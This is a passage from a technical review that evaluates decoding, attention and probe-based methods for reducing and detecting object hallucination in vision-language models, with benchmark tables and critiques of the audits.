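The score is positive if noise makes the token less probable and negative if noise makes it more probable. The method then multiplies p by 1 + α × VGS and rescales the results to add up to 1. At the default strength, α = 1, the correction is smaller than VCD's. For the clear photograph in the worked example, it would reduce "knife" from 62% to 52%, leaving it slightly more probable than "fork". For the weak photograph, it would change almost nothing, because p and p* are nearly equal.

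The table compares overall scores out of 100 with greedy decoding. VQA-RAD contains questions about several types of scan, and MIMIC-Diff-VQA about chest X-rays.

| Model | VQA-RAD, greedy | VQA-RAD, VGS | MIMIC-Diff-VQA, greedy | MIMIC-Diff-VQA, VGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 53.6 | 57.8 | 35.4 | 39.9 |
| CheXagent | 49.2 | 50.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| MedGemma | 56.3 | 64.5 | 43.2 | 52.3 |

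VGS-Decoding improved every score, though the gains for CheXagent were tiny. It takes about twice as long as greedy decoding. The largest gains, on MedGemma, may not come mainly from better use of the image, because DoLa, which compares early and late layers of the model and needs no degraded image, raised the same two MedGemma scores to 63.4 and 48.6.

Kolli and colleagues assume that a hallucinated token keeps or gains probability when noise hides the image, which fits errors that come from the language prior. But if a model mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, noise may hide the fold and make the false diagnosis less probable. VGS-Decoding would then strengthen that diagnosis.

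### How confident can an error be before these methods cannot change it?

ReWEIGH, VEGD and VGS-Decoding apply whether or not the model is uncertain, but they can still leave a confident error in place because their formulas limit how much they can change a token's score. The next table gives the highest probability the model's preferred token can have and still be replaced by each method, assuming every other condition favours a change. These limits follow from the published formulas and settings.

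| Method | Highest probability it can overturn | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| VCD and ONLY | 91% | Above this, the cut at β = 0.1 leaves only one token |
| CAI's contrast with text | 83% | The weight λ = 3 is too small to reverse a larger lead |
| ReWEIGH on LLaVA-1.5 | 75% | The penalty cannot exceed 1.1 logits |
| VEGD | 71% | Above this, the cut at β = 0.4 leaves only one token |
| VGS-Decoding | 71% | At α = 1, the correction can at most double a rival's probability |

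VCD discards any token whose probability is less than a tenth of the leading token's. If the leading token has a probability of 92%, all the others together have only 8%, so none of them survives the cut and the contrast cannot change which token is chosen. Leng and colleagues describe this as a safeguard for straightforward decisions, but it protects confident hallucinations just as well as confident right answers.

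In the dark photograph of the dinner table, the model gave "there is a knife" a probability of 87%. Of these methods, just VCD and ONLY could reverse that answer by changing the scores, and they would need a large difference between their two predictions, which a dark photograph is unlikely to provide. CAI and VEGD also alter attention before combining scores, so they might lower the 87% first, and the limits on changing the scores would then apply to the resulting probability.

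The limits apply to a single token, but a method can also avoid an error by changing an earlier token. If the model writes "The pizza is on a table, with a", the word "fork" may follow almost automatically. A method that ends the sentence after "table" avoids "fork" without overriding a confident prediction. ReWEIGH appears to work partly in this way. The researchers compared its edits with those of a version that used probabilities instead of ranks, looking at the four tokens before each object. On LLaVA-1.5, of the changes that only the rank version made, 63% first affected structural words rather than content words.

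A one-word answer has no earlier words to change. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, ReWEIGH left LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at exactly 71.96%.

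## Do these methods improve the use of the image?

Contrastive decoding can raise a benchmark score without helping the model use the image. In two audits, simple changes that ignore the image matched or beat contrastive decoding in most comparisons. Some newer methods reduce hallucination compared with greedy decoding, but most of the evidence comes from the methods' developers, and part of the reduction occurs because the captions mention fewer objects.

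### Two other causes of the POPE gains

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) argues that contrastive decoding's gains on POPE have two causes unrelated to hallucination: a general push towards "yes" and a change from sampling to nearly greedy decoding.

Contrastive decoding subtracts the output of a run with a spoiled image, on the assumption that this run hallucinates more. On POPE, that would mean answering "yes" about absent objects more often. LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly did the opposite. On POPE's random questions about COCO photographs, it answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with the original images and 28.2% with VCD's noisy copies. Subtracting the output of a run biased towards "no" pushes the final answer towards "yes". Fauzan and Surya found a similar bias in thick fog, where most models answered "no" even when the object was there.

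Whether this shift raises accuracy depends on the direction of the model's original bias. The next table compares greedy decoding with and without VCD on two sets of POPE questions, one about COCO photographs and one about images from GQA.

| Questions | Method | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | False "yes" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy | 39.2% | 87.1% | 2.1% |
| | VCD | 46.4% | 88.6% | 7.8% |
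| GQA, adversarial | Greedy | 54.0% | 80.9% | 23.1% |
| | VCD | 63.3% | 78.0% | 35.3% |

The last column is the share of absent objects that the model reported as present. It follows from the other two, because half of POPE's questions concern absent objects:

false "yes" rate = share of "yes" answers − accuracy + 50%

On the COCO questions, VCD made the model hallucinate nearly four times as often. Accuracy still rose because the model also recognised more of the objects that were there. Higher POPE accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model hallucinates less.

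Yin and colleagues then built two sham methods that only make the model more likely to answer "yes". The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the second outputs "yes" whenever "yes" and "no" have similar probabilities. On the COCO questions they scored 87.6% and 89.6%, close to VCD's 88.6%. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, both beat VCD.

The second cause is the cut that removes unlikely tokens before the contrast. In one example, the model was asked about a phone that was not in the picture, and it gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Sampling would give the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. At its usual setting, the cut removes tokens below 9.12% in this example, so "yes" is removed and the model always answers "no". Greedy decoding gives the same answer without any contrast.

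To measure this effect, the researchers added only the cut to ordinary sampling. Across three models and three sets of GQA questions, the cut raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, and the full VCD method raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. The cut matched about half to nine-tenths of VCD's gain, which is less than the "nearly all" the researchers report and leaves up to 1.2 points unexplained.

Yin, Si and Wang also had a competing method, ClearSight, which strengthens the visual signal. A later audit is useful because its team proposes no method of its own.

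### Does the contrast single out false answers?

A correction that reduces hallucination should lower "yes" more when the object is absent than when it is present. In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, checked this question by question. They measured the push that the contrast gives to each answer:

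push = log-odds of "yes" (normal run) − log-odds of "yes" (spoiled run)

At the usual strength, contrastive decoding adds this number to the normal log-odds. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 9,000 POPE questions about COCO photographs. Under greedy decoding, it answered "yes" to 3,453 questions about objects that were present and to roughly 260 about objects that were absent.

| Method | AUROC | Average push on false "yes" | Average push on true "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
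|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false "yes" gets less of a push towards "yes" than a randomly chosen true one. VCD does no better than guessing on this measure, and it pushes almost every hallucination further towards "yes", so a stronger contrast would make the problem worse. ICD, which distorts the instruction instead of the image, pushes in the right direction, but only slightly. The median "yes" had log-odds of 3.16, or a probability of 96%, and a push of −0.17 would lower that to 95%.

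SID, which gives the second run only the least useful image vectors, is a partial exception. Bendre and colleagues conclude that no method separates false "yes" answers from true ones, but SID's AUROC of 0.691 is clearly above chance. They also report that whether an answer was false explains less than 3% of the variation in SID's push. This figure understates the difference between the groups, because only 7% of the "yes" answers were false, and with groups this unequal, an AUROC of 0.69 normally corresponds to about 3%. The stronger objection to SID is that it pushes both groups towards "yes", so it does not remove false answers.

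A result near 0.5 could also mean that the test was too insensitive to detect a useful push. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the object was present. They converted its predictions into an artificial push, which scored an AUROC of 0.885 on the same test. The test could therefore detect a useful push, and the model held information about the object that the contrast did not use.

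Another control removed all differences between questions. Instead of the contrast, the researchers added one constant to the log-odds of "yes" on every question.

| Change to the log-odds of "yes" | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 85.49% |
| VCD's separate push for each question | 85.04% |
| VCD's average push (+1.23) on every question | 86.48% |
| Best constant (+0.84) on every question | 86.86% |

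A constant contains no information about any image, so if adding one does as well as VCD, VCD's question-by-question differences contribute nothing to the score. Adding 0.84 has the same effect as lowering the probability needed to answer "yes" from 50% to 30%. The best constant had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose it on the same 9,000 questions. A constant equal to VCD's average push had no such tuning and still beat VCD by 1.4 points.

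The constants do not reduce hallucination either. A positive constant can turn "no" into "yes" but never the reverse, so every false "yes" remains. According to the formula above, VCD itself raised the false "yes" rate in this test from 5.7% to about 13%.

### Greedy decoding and random noise as controls

Yes-or-no questions might be a poor test of a method designed for longer text, so Bendre and colleagues also tested captioning on 500 COCO photographs. The table gives the CHAIR-S scores. All the contrastive runs used sampling and the usual cutoff.

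| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the cut only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The greedy row shows how much a developer could gain just by not sampling words at random. Compared with sampling, VCD seems to raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 2.4 points, while greedy decoding raises it by 8.4 points and needs no second run.

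The cut-only row shows the effect of a contrastive method's cut without its contrast. Adding the contrast made the captions worse in five of six comparisons. The exception was SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which still did not beat greedy decoding.

As a further check, the researchers replaced the contrast with random noise that had the same average and spread, and kept the cut. If the contrast carried useful information about the image, hallucination should have increased, but it did not. CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 51.4% when noise replaced VCD's contrast and 51.5% when it replaced SID's.

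The noise is redrawn at each step, but it is unclear from the description whether each candidate word gets its own draw. If the same number were added to every word's score, it would cancel out in the softmax, and the control would be the same as the cut alone. The contrast looks unnecessary either way. Small gaps in these results could easily be chance, because a share near 50% among 500 captions has a standard error of about 2.2 points. VCD's 57.2% is well above greedy decoding's 50.0%, but the noise result is not clearly different from either greedy or the cut.

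The researchers also looked at which object words the contrast raised or lowered among the ten leading candidates at each step. SID on LLaVA-1.5-7B worked as intended, raising 58.7% of the words for real objects and lowering 61.2% of those for false ones. None of the other eight combinations of model and method clearly separated real objects from false ones in this way.

For long answers, the cut brings sampling somewhat closer to greedy decoding, but the claim that it turns one into the other is too strong. With the cut at its usual setting, LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to 60 open questions shared 41% of their distinct tokens with the greedy answers, compared with 34% without the cut. The cut mainly removes unlikely words, which is apparently enough to prevent many hallucinations.

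### Fewer errors by saying less

A method can avoid errors by making fewer claims, without understanding the image any better. For example, a caption that mentions only the table cannot contain a false knife, but it also leaves out the real fork. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues called this risk suppression in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (September 2026). They tested six methods on three 7-billion-parameter models and measured object recall, the share of real objects that the captions mentioned. Results for two of the models follow.

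| Method | LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-NeXT, recall | LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 33.0% | 64.7% | 46.6% | 79.6% |
| VCD | 42.6% | 69.9% | 53.8% | 80.0% |
| M3ID | 40.8% | 65.2% | 56.2% | 82.2% |
| AGLA | 29.6% | 59.4% | 55.2% | 78.2% |
| AFTER | 25.8% | 62.9% | 39.6% | 76.5% |
| CAAC | 30.0% | 64.8% | 38.2% | 74.4% |
| CEI | 30.6% | 64.5% | 31.0% | 68.6% |

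VCD and M3ID, the two contrastive methods, made the captions mention more real objects and more false ones. Most of the other methods reduced both. On LLaVA-NeXT, the correlation between CHAIR-S and recall was 0.73. With only seven points, a correlation that strong could arise by chance about 6% of the time, but the correlation was also high on the other models, at about 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.79 for InstructBLIP.

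Fazli and colleagues single out CAAC and CEI, both their own, as the methods that kept recall while reducing hallucination. But the methods kept recall only on LLaVA-NeXT, where they lowered CHAIR-S by about three points or less. On LLaVA-1.5, where they reduced hallucination much more, recall fell by 5 points with one method and 11 with the other.

A longer caption can cover less of the image. AFTER, which edits the model's internal activations, lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's captions from 173 to 216 tokens, but they mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the image.

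Under risk suppression, methods drop objects selectively. On InstructBLIP, AFTER lowered recall from 75.7% to 69.4% and cut the share of mentioned objects that were false from 15.9% to 7.6%. Random omission would have left that share unchanged. A method could achieve the same result without new information from the image by leaving out the objects the model was least sure of. Omitting some real objects to avoid false ones may suit a medical report but frustrate a blind user who wants to know what is on the table.

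The trade-off between reducing hallucinations and mentioning real objects also varies. On AMBER, CAAC lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a hallucination from 31.3% to 23.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 48.7% to 48.3%. That is a smaller loss than the overall correlation suggests, though this result also comes from the method's developers.

Fazli and colleagues also tested whether the methods improve vision more generally, using MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions selected because they require the image. Accuracy on fine-grained perception, the perception of small visual details, fell in 14 of 18 combinations of model and method. Without the methods, the models scored only 27% to 32% on these questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. There are only 250 such questions, so changes of a few points are weak evidence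 of harm. But the results do show that lower hallucination scores did not bring a general improvement in perceiving detail.

The baseline used greedy decoding, while AGLA's published code samples by default, so some of AGLA's poor results may come from sampling.

### What does "regular decoding" mean?

Baselines labeled only "regular" often use sampling. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) lists regular and greedy decoding separately, so readers can see how much the choice matters. The test uses part of MMVP, a benchmark of images that differ in ways vision encoders tend to miss.

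| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| "Regular" | 59.02% | 55.74% |
| Greedy | 57.38% | 63.93% |
| VCD | 60.66% | 52.46% |
| Energy-guided | 64.75% | 64.75% |

On InstructBLIP, the new method gains nine points over regular (sampled) decoding but less than one over greedy decoding. The percentages fit a set of 122 questions, so the gain over greedy decoding is a single question. On LLaVA-1.5, greedy decoding was slightly worse than regular decoding, so the new method gained more over greedy decoding than over regular decoding. A sampled baseline usually makes a method look better than it is, but not always, and developers can show whether it does by reporting both comparisons.

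Several recent papers test their methods with more than one decoding strategy. *Prefill-Time Intervention for Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses greedy decoding, beam search and sampling, with the same settings for the rival methods. It calls the sampling method nucleus sampling, but its threshold of 1.0 excludes no tokens, so this is plain sampling. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) repeats its POPE and CHAIR tests on LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding and reports that its gains remain.

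*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a gain that does not depend on sampling. Its method, which shifts the model's internal activations, raised accuracy on MMVP from 30.3% to 54.3% with greedy decoding and from 32.3% to 53.1% with sampling. The gain with greedy decoding rules out the second of the two causes that Yin and colleagues identified, but not a general lean towards one answer.

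### Methods that beat greedy decoding

Some attention methods improve on greedy decoding without contrastive decoding. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* adjusts attention to the image and lowers CHAIR-S from 47.9% to 24.2% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 44.3% to 23.8% on the 13B model. Every method in that comparison that intervenes in the model builds on greedy decoding, so a switch from sampling to greedy decoding cannot explain the drop.

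Risk suppression might explain part of the drop in false objects. The paper reports that F1, which combines precision and recall, stayed close to the best baselines, but F1 can stay stable even when a model misses more of the objects in the image. Greedy decoding had an F1 of 77.0, and 13.6% of the objects it mentioned were false. The new method reduced that share to 5.9%. If F1 had stayed at exactly 77.0, recall would have fallen from about 69% to 65%.

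PAI, which strengthens attention to the whole image, has a much worse trade-off. In the ReWEIGH paper's tests, PAI lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-S from 52.6% to 42.4%, but recall fell from 77.3% to 67.1%. Accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions dropped from 72% to 38%.

ReWEIGH itself, which penalises words with less visual support than usual, came out better. All the figures below are for greedy decoding.

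| Model | CHAIR-S, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.6% → 44.8% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.6% → 25.4% | 58.2% → 58.7% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 49.6% → 46.0% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 34.0% → 32.6% | 64.8% → 63.7% |

Hallucination fell on every model, while recall rose slightly on two and fell slightly on two. ReWEIGH lost most of its gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B when given visual evidence from the wrong photograph, a control similar to Bendre and colleagues' noise test. This is better evidence of improved image use than there is for any of the contrastive methods, although no independent team has confirmed it yet.

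Methods also differ in their side effects. *Capturing Gaze Shifts for Guidance* (2025) introduces an attention method called GIFT and finds that it scores about the same as greedy decoding on two general benchmarks, while rival methods sometimes score worse. This supports the concern that some methods, though not all, weaken a model's general abilities.

### Can a better contrast answer the criticism?

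Some researchers accept parts of the criticism and try to repair the contrast. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Logits*, agree that the cut has nothing to do with suppressing hallucination. They argue that it exists to limit damage from the subtraction, which also penalises ordinary words such as "the" and "of" because the spoiled run predicts them just as well. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD's captions scored lower than those from ordinary decoding on several measures of text quality.

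Their solution is to contrast attention instead of word scores. At each step, the model computes its attention weights A with the original image and with the spoiled one, and combines them:

new attention = (1 + α) × A(original) − α × A(spoiled)

One refinement amplifies the original attention where spoiling the image weakens it, because the weakening is taken as a sign of useful content. Where spoiling the image strengthens attention, the method subtracts instead. Chen and colleagues report more coherent text and fewer hallucinations without the cut.

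This removes one of the two confounding causes, but the method still uses the difference between a normal and a spoiled run to locate the error. Bendre and colleagues found that this difference is a weak indicator of whether an answer is false when VCD measures it in word scores. It may be more informative when measured in attention weights, and replacing it with random changes of the same size would test this directly.

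Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, apply the usual contrast only when a small classifier detects a risk of hallucination. They note that applying it at every step can spoil correct text and even introduce hallucinations into captions that had none. Using 5,000 COCO images, they recorded the model's attention in the words leading up to each noun, then trained the classifier to recognise the patterns that precede a false one.

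Before the model wrote a false noun, its attention was more scattered. It attended less to the text it had already written and, in the middle and later layers, more to the image. These patterns do not fit a simple account that the model hallucinates because it ignores the image and follows its own text.

Better timing limits the damage to correct words, but it doesn't change whether the contrast raises or lowers a false object's score. If the contrast raises that score as often as it lowers it, even perfect timing will not reliably remove the object. Hu and colleagues report that HALMES improves existing contrastive methods. One way to test whether the contrast itself causes the improvement would be to have the same classifier trigger greedy decoding or random noise in its place.

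### SAFE as a probe of visual grounding

A contrast might still be useful for finding doubtful words, even if it is poor at correcting them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, propose this use for their method, SAFE. It runs the model once with the image and once with the image vectors set to zero, then compares the probability P of each candidate word w:

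score(w) = ln P(w with image) − ln P(w without image)

A score near zero suggests that the word comes from the language prior. SAFE can report the score or use it to penalise such words.

The score is a weak detector of hallucinations. It separated hallucinated words from the rest with an AUROC of 0.588 on captions of 50 COCO images, and 0.574 on a larger sample of 100 images, with 115 hallucinated words among 9,397. When Zhao and colleagues averaged the score over each caption, it was no better than guessing at identifying captions that contained a hallucination.

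Zhao and colleagues point out that entropy (AUROC 0.380) and token confidence (0.401) did worse than SAFE on the 50 images. But reversing a score with an AUROC below 0.5 makes it better than chance, so low entropy would have predicted hallucinated words with an AUROC of 0.620, slightly better than SAFE. This seems to contradict Ha and colleagues, who found higher entropy at hallucinated nouns than at correct ones. The results may differ because Zhao and colleagues appear to have compared false objects with all the other words in a caption, including many that are hard to predict and don't name objects.

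SAFE's results as a remedy vary widely between benchmarks. Its best result is on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions whose answers a GPT model scores from 0 to 6. LLaVA-1.5 averaged 3.55 with SAFE and at most 1.69 with any other method tested. This lead should be treated with caution because the baseline scores are low. The unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 2.76 on the same questions in the ReWEIGH paper, which used greedy decoding and a different GPT judge.

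On CHAIR, SAFE lowered the share of captions with a false object from 56.2% under beam search to 53.0%, but recall fell from 76.4% to 74.6% and the captions became shorter. The number of hallucinated tokens per 100 fell only from 16.2 to 16.0. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from more cautious text, and that SAFE takes about twice as long as comparable methods. Another drawback appears in one of their own examples, where the model was asked for an attractive product description of some Mario mugs and, with SAFE, described three mugs on a shelf instead.

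Like the score in VGS-Decoding, SAFE's cannot expose an error that comes from a misread part of the image.

### Small models and clear photographs

The audits cover a narrow range of models and pictures. Bendre and colleagues' question-by-question analysis uses one model from 2023 and one benchmark. Their caption tests include two newer models, but none with more than 8 billion parameters. Fazli and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models. ReWEIGH was tested on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Outsiders do not have the access to leading commercial models that most of these methods need.

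Most of the photographs come from COCO, and CHAIR covers only 80 types of object. A method could stop a model from mentioning forks and handbags that aren't in these photographs, yet leave it just as likely to misread the dose on a medicine label.

The published results rarely include confidence. POPE, CHAIR and AMBER don't measure it, so a method could score well by removing only the low-confidence errors that a confidence gate would have caught. Bendre and colleagues' median confidence of 96% for "yes" answers is a rare exception, but it combines correct and incorrect answers. It is also above 91%, the point at which VCD's own cutoff leaves the model only one possible answer.

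None of the three audits tested the methods on photographs that were already dark, blurred or foggy. VCD's push towards "yes" might correct some of the false "no" answers that models give in fog, but it could also make them report more objects that are not there. In very thick fog it might do neither, because the two runs would hardly differ.

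## Can the system withhold an answer instead?

A system can decline to give a doubtful answer, ask for a better photograph or pass the question to a person. This prevents an error only if the answer is flagged as doubtful, and a confidence score doesn't flag errors the model makes with high confidence. Developers can add a check that doesn't rely on confidence, such as a test of whether the answer depends on the image. Several such checks detect false objects well in captions of ordinary photographs, but at least one of them hardly responds to the image. These checks also reject some correct answers.

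### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a system that can decline. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage = answers given / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Neither selective risk nor coverage means much alone. A system that answers only three questions in a hundred, all correctly, has a selective risk of zero but is almost useless.

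In the earlier example of 200 answers, a confidence gate at 0.9 let through 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, for a coverage of 50% and a selective risk of 20%. Suppose the developer adds a check of visual support that flags 15 of the 20 confident errors and mistakenly flags 10 of the 80 right answers. The system now gives 75 answers, five of them wrong, so risk falls to 6.7% and coverage to 37.5%. The check helps because it can separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same confidence score. Withholding 25 of the 100 answers at random would leave the risk at about 20%.

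*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) applied these measures to questions about images. The best models of the time were over 70% accurate on VQA v2, a standard collection of questions about photographs. But with a softmax probability threshold set to keep risk at 1%, they could answer fewer than 7.5% of the questions. The researchers then trained a small network, called a selector, to predict from the model's internal representations whether its answer was right. For one model, this raised coverage at 1% risk from 6.8% to 15.6%.

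That target is stricter than it sounds because disagreement between people added to the risk. Ten people had answered each question, and a model's answer that matched only one or two of theirs counted as partly wrong.

Whitehead and colleagues also proposed a single score that combines coverage and risk. A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns zero, and a wrong answer loses c points, where c reflects how serious an error would be in the intended use. The table shows this score for the 200 answers.

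| Policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score, c = 1 | c = 10 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 30% | 0.40 | −2.30 | −29.30 |
| Gate at 0.9 | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | −0.60 | −9.60 |
| Gate and visual check | 37.5% | 6.7% | 0.33 | 0.10 | −2.15 |
| Answer nothing | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a threshold, which is 50% for c = 1, 91% for c = 10 and 99% for c = 100. After the visual check, 93% of the remaining answers are right. That is high enough if an error loses ten points, but if it loses a hundred, this system should not answer at all.

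### Reading the model's internal state before it writes

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict a hallucination before the model generates any text. After the model processes the image and question as usual, a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples, estimates the risk from the model's internal vector at the last token of the question. This takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, and the system can then decline to answer or send the question to a stronger model.

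The researchers collected 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE and AMBER, and tested eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They trained the probes on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. GPT-4 labelled the answers as hallucinated or not, and its labels matched the human consensus on 97% of a sample of 200.

The probe separated hallucinations from other answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on seven of the eight models, but only 0.61 on FastVLM-7B, so a team can't assume that the method will work on its own model.

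A probe with a high AUROC can still cause many needless refusals when hallucinations are rare. At the threshold that best balanced missed hallucinations against needless refusals, the probes for the seven models flagged 57% to 80% of hallucinations, but only about half of the answers they flagged were hallucinations. Gemma 3 12B, for example, hallucinated on about 11% of the questions. Its probe's results imply that the system would answer about 87% of questions (coverage) and hallucinate on just under 4% of those (selective risk), with 57 needless refusals per 1,000 questions.

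These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kogilathota and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test questions. The probe may also learn which topics are difficult instead of whether the model has read a particular image. The models hallucinated on 47% of questions about video sequences and 7% of questions about attributes such as colour, so recognising the topic would help predict hallucination. Topic cannot fully explain the probe's performance, since the average AUROC within the attribute questions was 0.86. The average was 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity and 0.46 for those about video, which is no better than guessing.

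The results do not separate confident hallucinations from uncertain ones. If the probe mostly catches errors that a confidence gate would also catch, adding the probe to the gate would reduce risk much less than in the example of 200 answers.

### Tying a word to a region of the image

Another approach checks each object word as the model produces it. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements of how well a word is tied to part of the image.

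The first measures how scattered the model's attention is. The method takes the tenth of the image patches with the most attention, joins neighbouring ones into clusters and discards very small clusters. If m is the amount of attention in the remaining clusters, and H is the entropy of attention over the other patches on a scale from 0 to 1, then

dispersion = (1 − m) × H

A word with m = 0.6 and H = 0.5 scores 0.2, while one with m = 0.1 and H = 0.9 scores 0.81 and is more likely to be false.

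The other measurement compares the word's internal vector with the vector of each patch and averages the similarity scores of the closest matches. This average should be higher for a television that appears in the image than for an invented table, because no patch should match the table well. A classifier combines both measurements from every layer of the model.

On captions of COCO photographs, the classifier's AUROC was 0.88 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B. It did worse on POPE's yes-or-no questions, with an AUROC of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.41 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Only 217 of the 3,556 answers were hallucinations. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.41 would mean that the classifier caught 89 of them and wrongly flagged 128 correct answers.

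*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* calculates entropy, a measure of how scattered the model's attention is, over types of object instead of image patches. A separate model first labels the regions of the image, so attention spread over a large sofa or over three dogs counts as concentrated. The reliability score is the total attention on the image multiplied by one minus this entropy, so a word scores well only if the vision-language model's attention to the image is both strong and focused.

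### The Prelim Attention Score

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Florida measure attention to the text instead. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, argue that a model often invents an object by inferring it from what it has already written. Their Prelim Attention Score adds up the attention that an object word gives to the earlier words of the reply, averaged over the H attention heads of the model's first layer:

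PAS = (1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(j)

Here Aₕ(j) is the attention that head h gives to earlier word j. A higher score means a higher risk of hallucination. The model already computes these attention weights, so the score needs no extra run. Its AUROC averaged 0.85 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra on two collections of photographs.

*Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), a laboratory news release, quotes one of the researchers calling PAS a "real-time, plug-and-play metric". The release suggests that PAS could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging, engineering diagrams and remote sensing.

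The formula limits such uses. If the reply is a single token such as "yes", there are no earlier words, so PAS is always zero, the safest possible score. PAS therefore doesn't distinguish right single-token answers from wrong ones, however poor the photograph.

### Do internal signals hold up under changed conditions?

Hallucinated objects tend to appear late in a caption, and later words have more preceding text to attend to. A detector could therefore score well just by responding to a word's position. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). On captions of 5,000 COCO photographs, they compared the AUROC of PAS and six other detectors with that of word position alone.

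| Model | PAS | Word position | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Average of six models | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Counting words, without using the image or the meaning of the text, worked almost as well as PAS. To test whether PAS depended on position, the researchers either deleted the sentences before an object word or replaced them with neutral text. PAS fell when they deleted the sentences but hardly changed when they replaced them, which removed the same information but kept the word in roughly the same place. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the fall.

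Another test kept the captions but replaced the photographs with a plain grey image. A detector that relies on the image should then fail. Entropy and token probability fell to chance or below, while PAS performed almost as well as before on LLaVA-1.5-13B. A few other combinations of model and detector responded to both position and the image.

When Chen and colleagues changed the prompt to ask LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the caption and PAS's performance fell to near chance. A blind user who asks what is lying on the floor might get the same kind of description.

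The detectors that read internal signals were clearly better than entropy and token probability at finding false objects that the model would also predict from a grey image, but they had no consistent advantage on false objects that depended on the photograph. These checks may therefore help least when the model misreads something in the picture, such as mistaking a shadow for a handbag.

Combining signals worked better than using any one alone. A classifier that used only word position had an AUROC of 0.83 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, and one that used position and all seven detectors reached 0.89. Entropy and token probability improved the result even when added to all the internal signals, which supports using a confidence gate together with a separate check.

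The study did not test HALP or Nguyen and colleagues' classifier. HALP runs before the model writes anything, so it can't rely on word position, but it may rely on other shortcuts, such as topic. A team can run the grey-image test on any detector it plans to use.

### Checking the image first

Before the model runs, ordinary software can check whether a request includes an image file and whether the file opens. If either check fails, the software can prompt the user for the image, which would prevent the descriptions of absent images that Asadi and colleagues provoked.

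An image file may open correctly and still be too poor to answer from. Software can measure brightness and sharpness, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for what the user is asking. A dim photograph of a kitchen may be clear enough to show whether there is a table but not whether there is a knife. Ferdous recommends checking the image first, as do Fauzan and Surya, but none of them tested this. Vo and colleagues used a classifier to distinguish degraded images from images of unfamiliar subjects. Their work is encouraging, although the damage in their training and test images was artificial.

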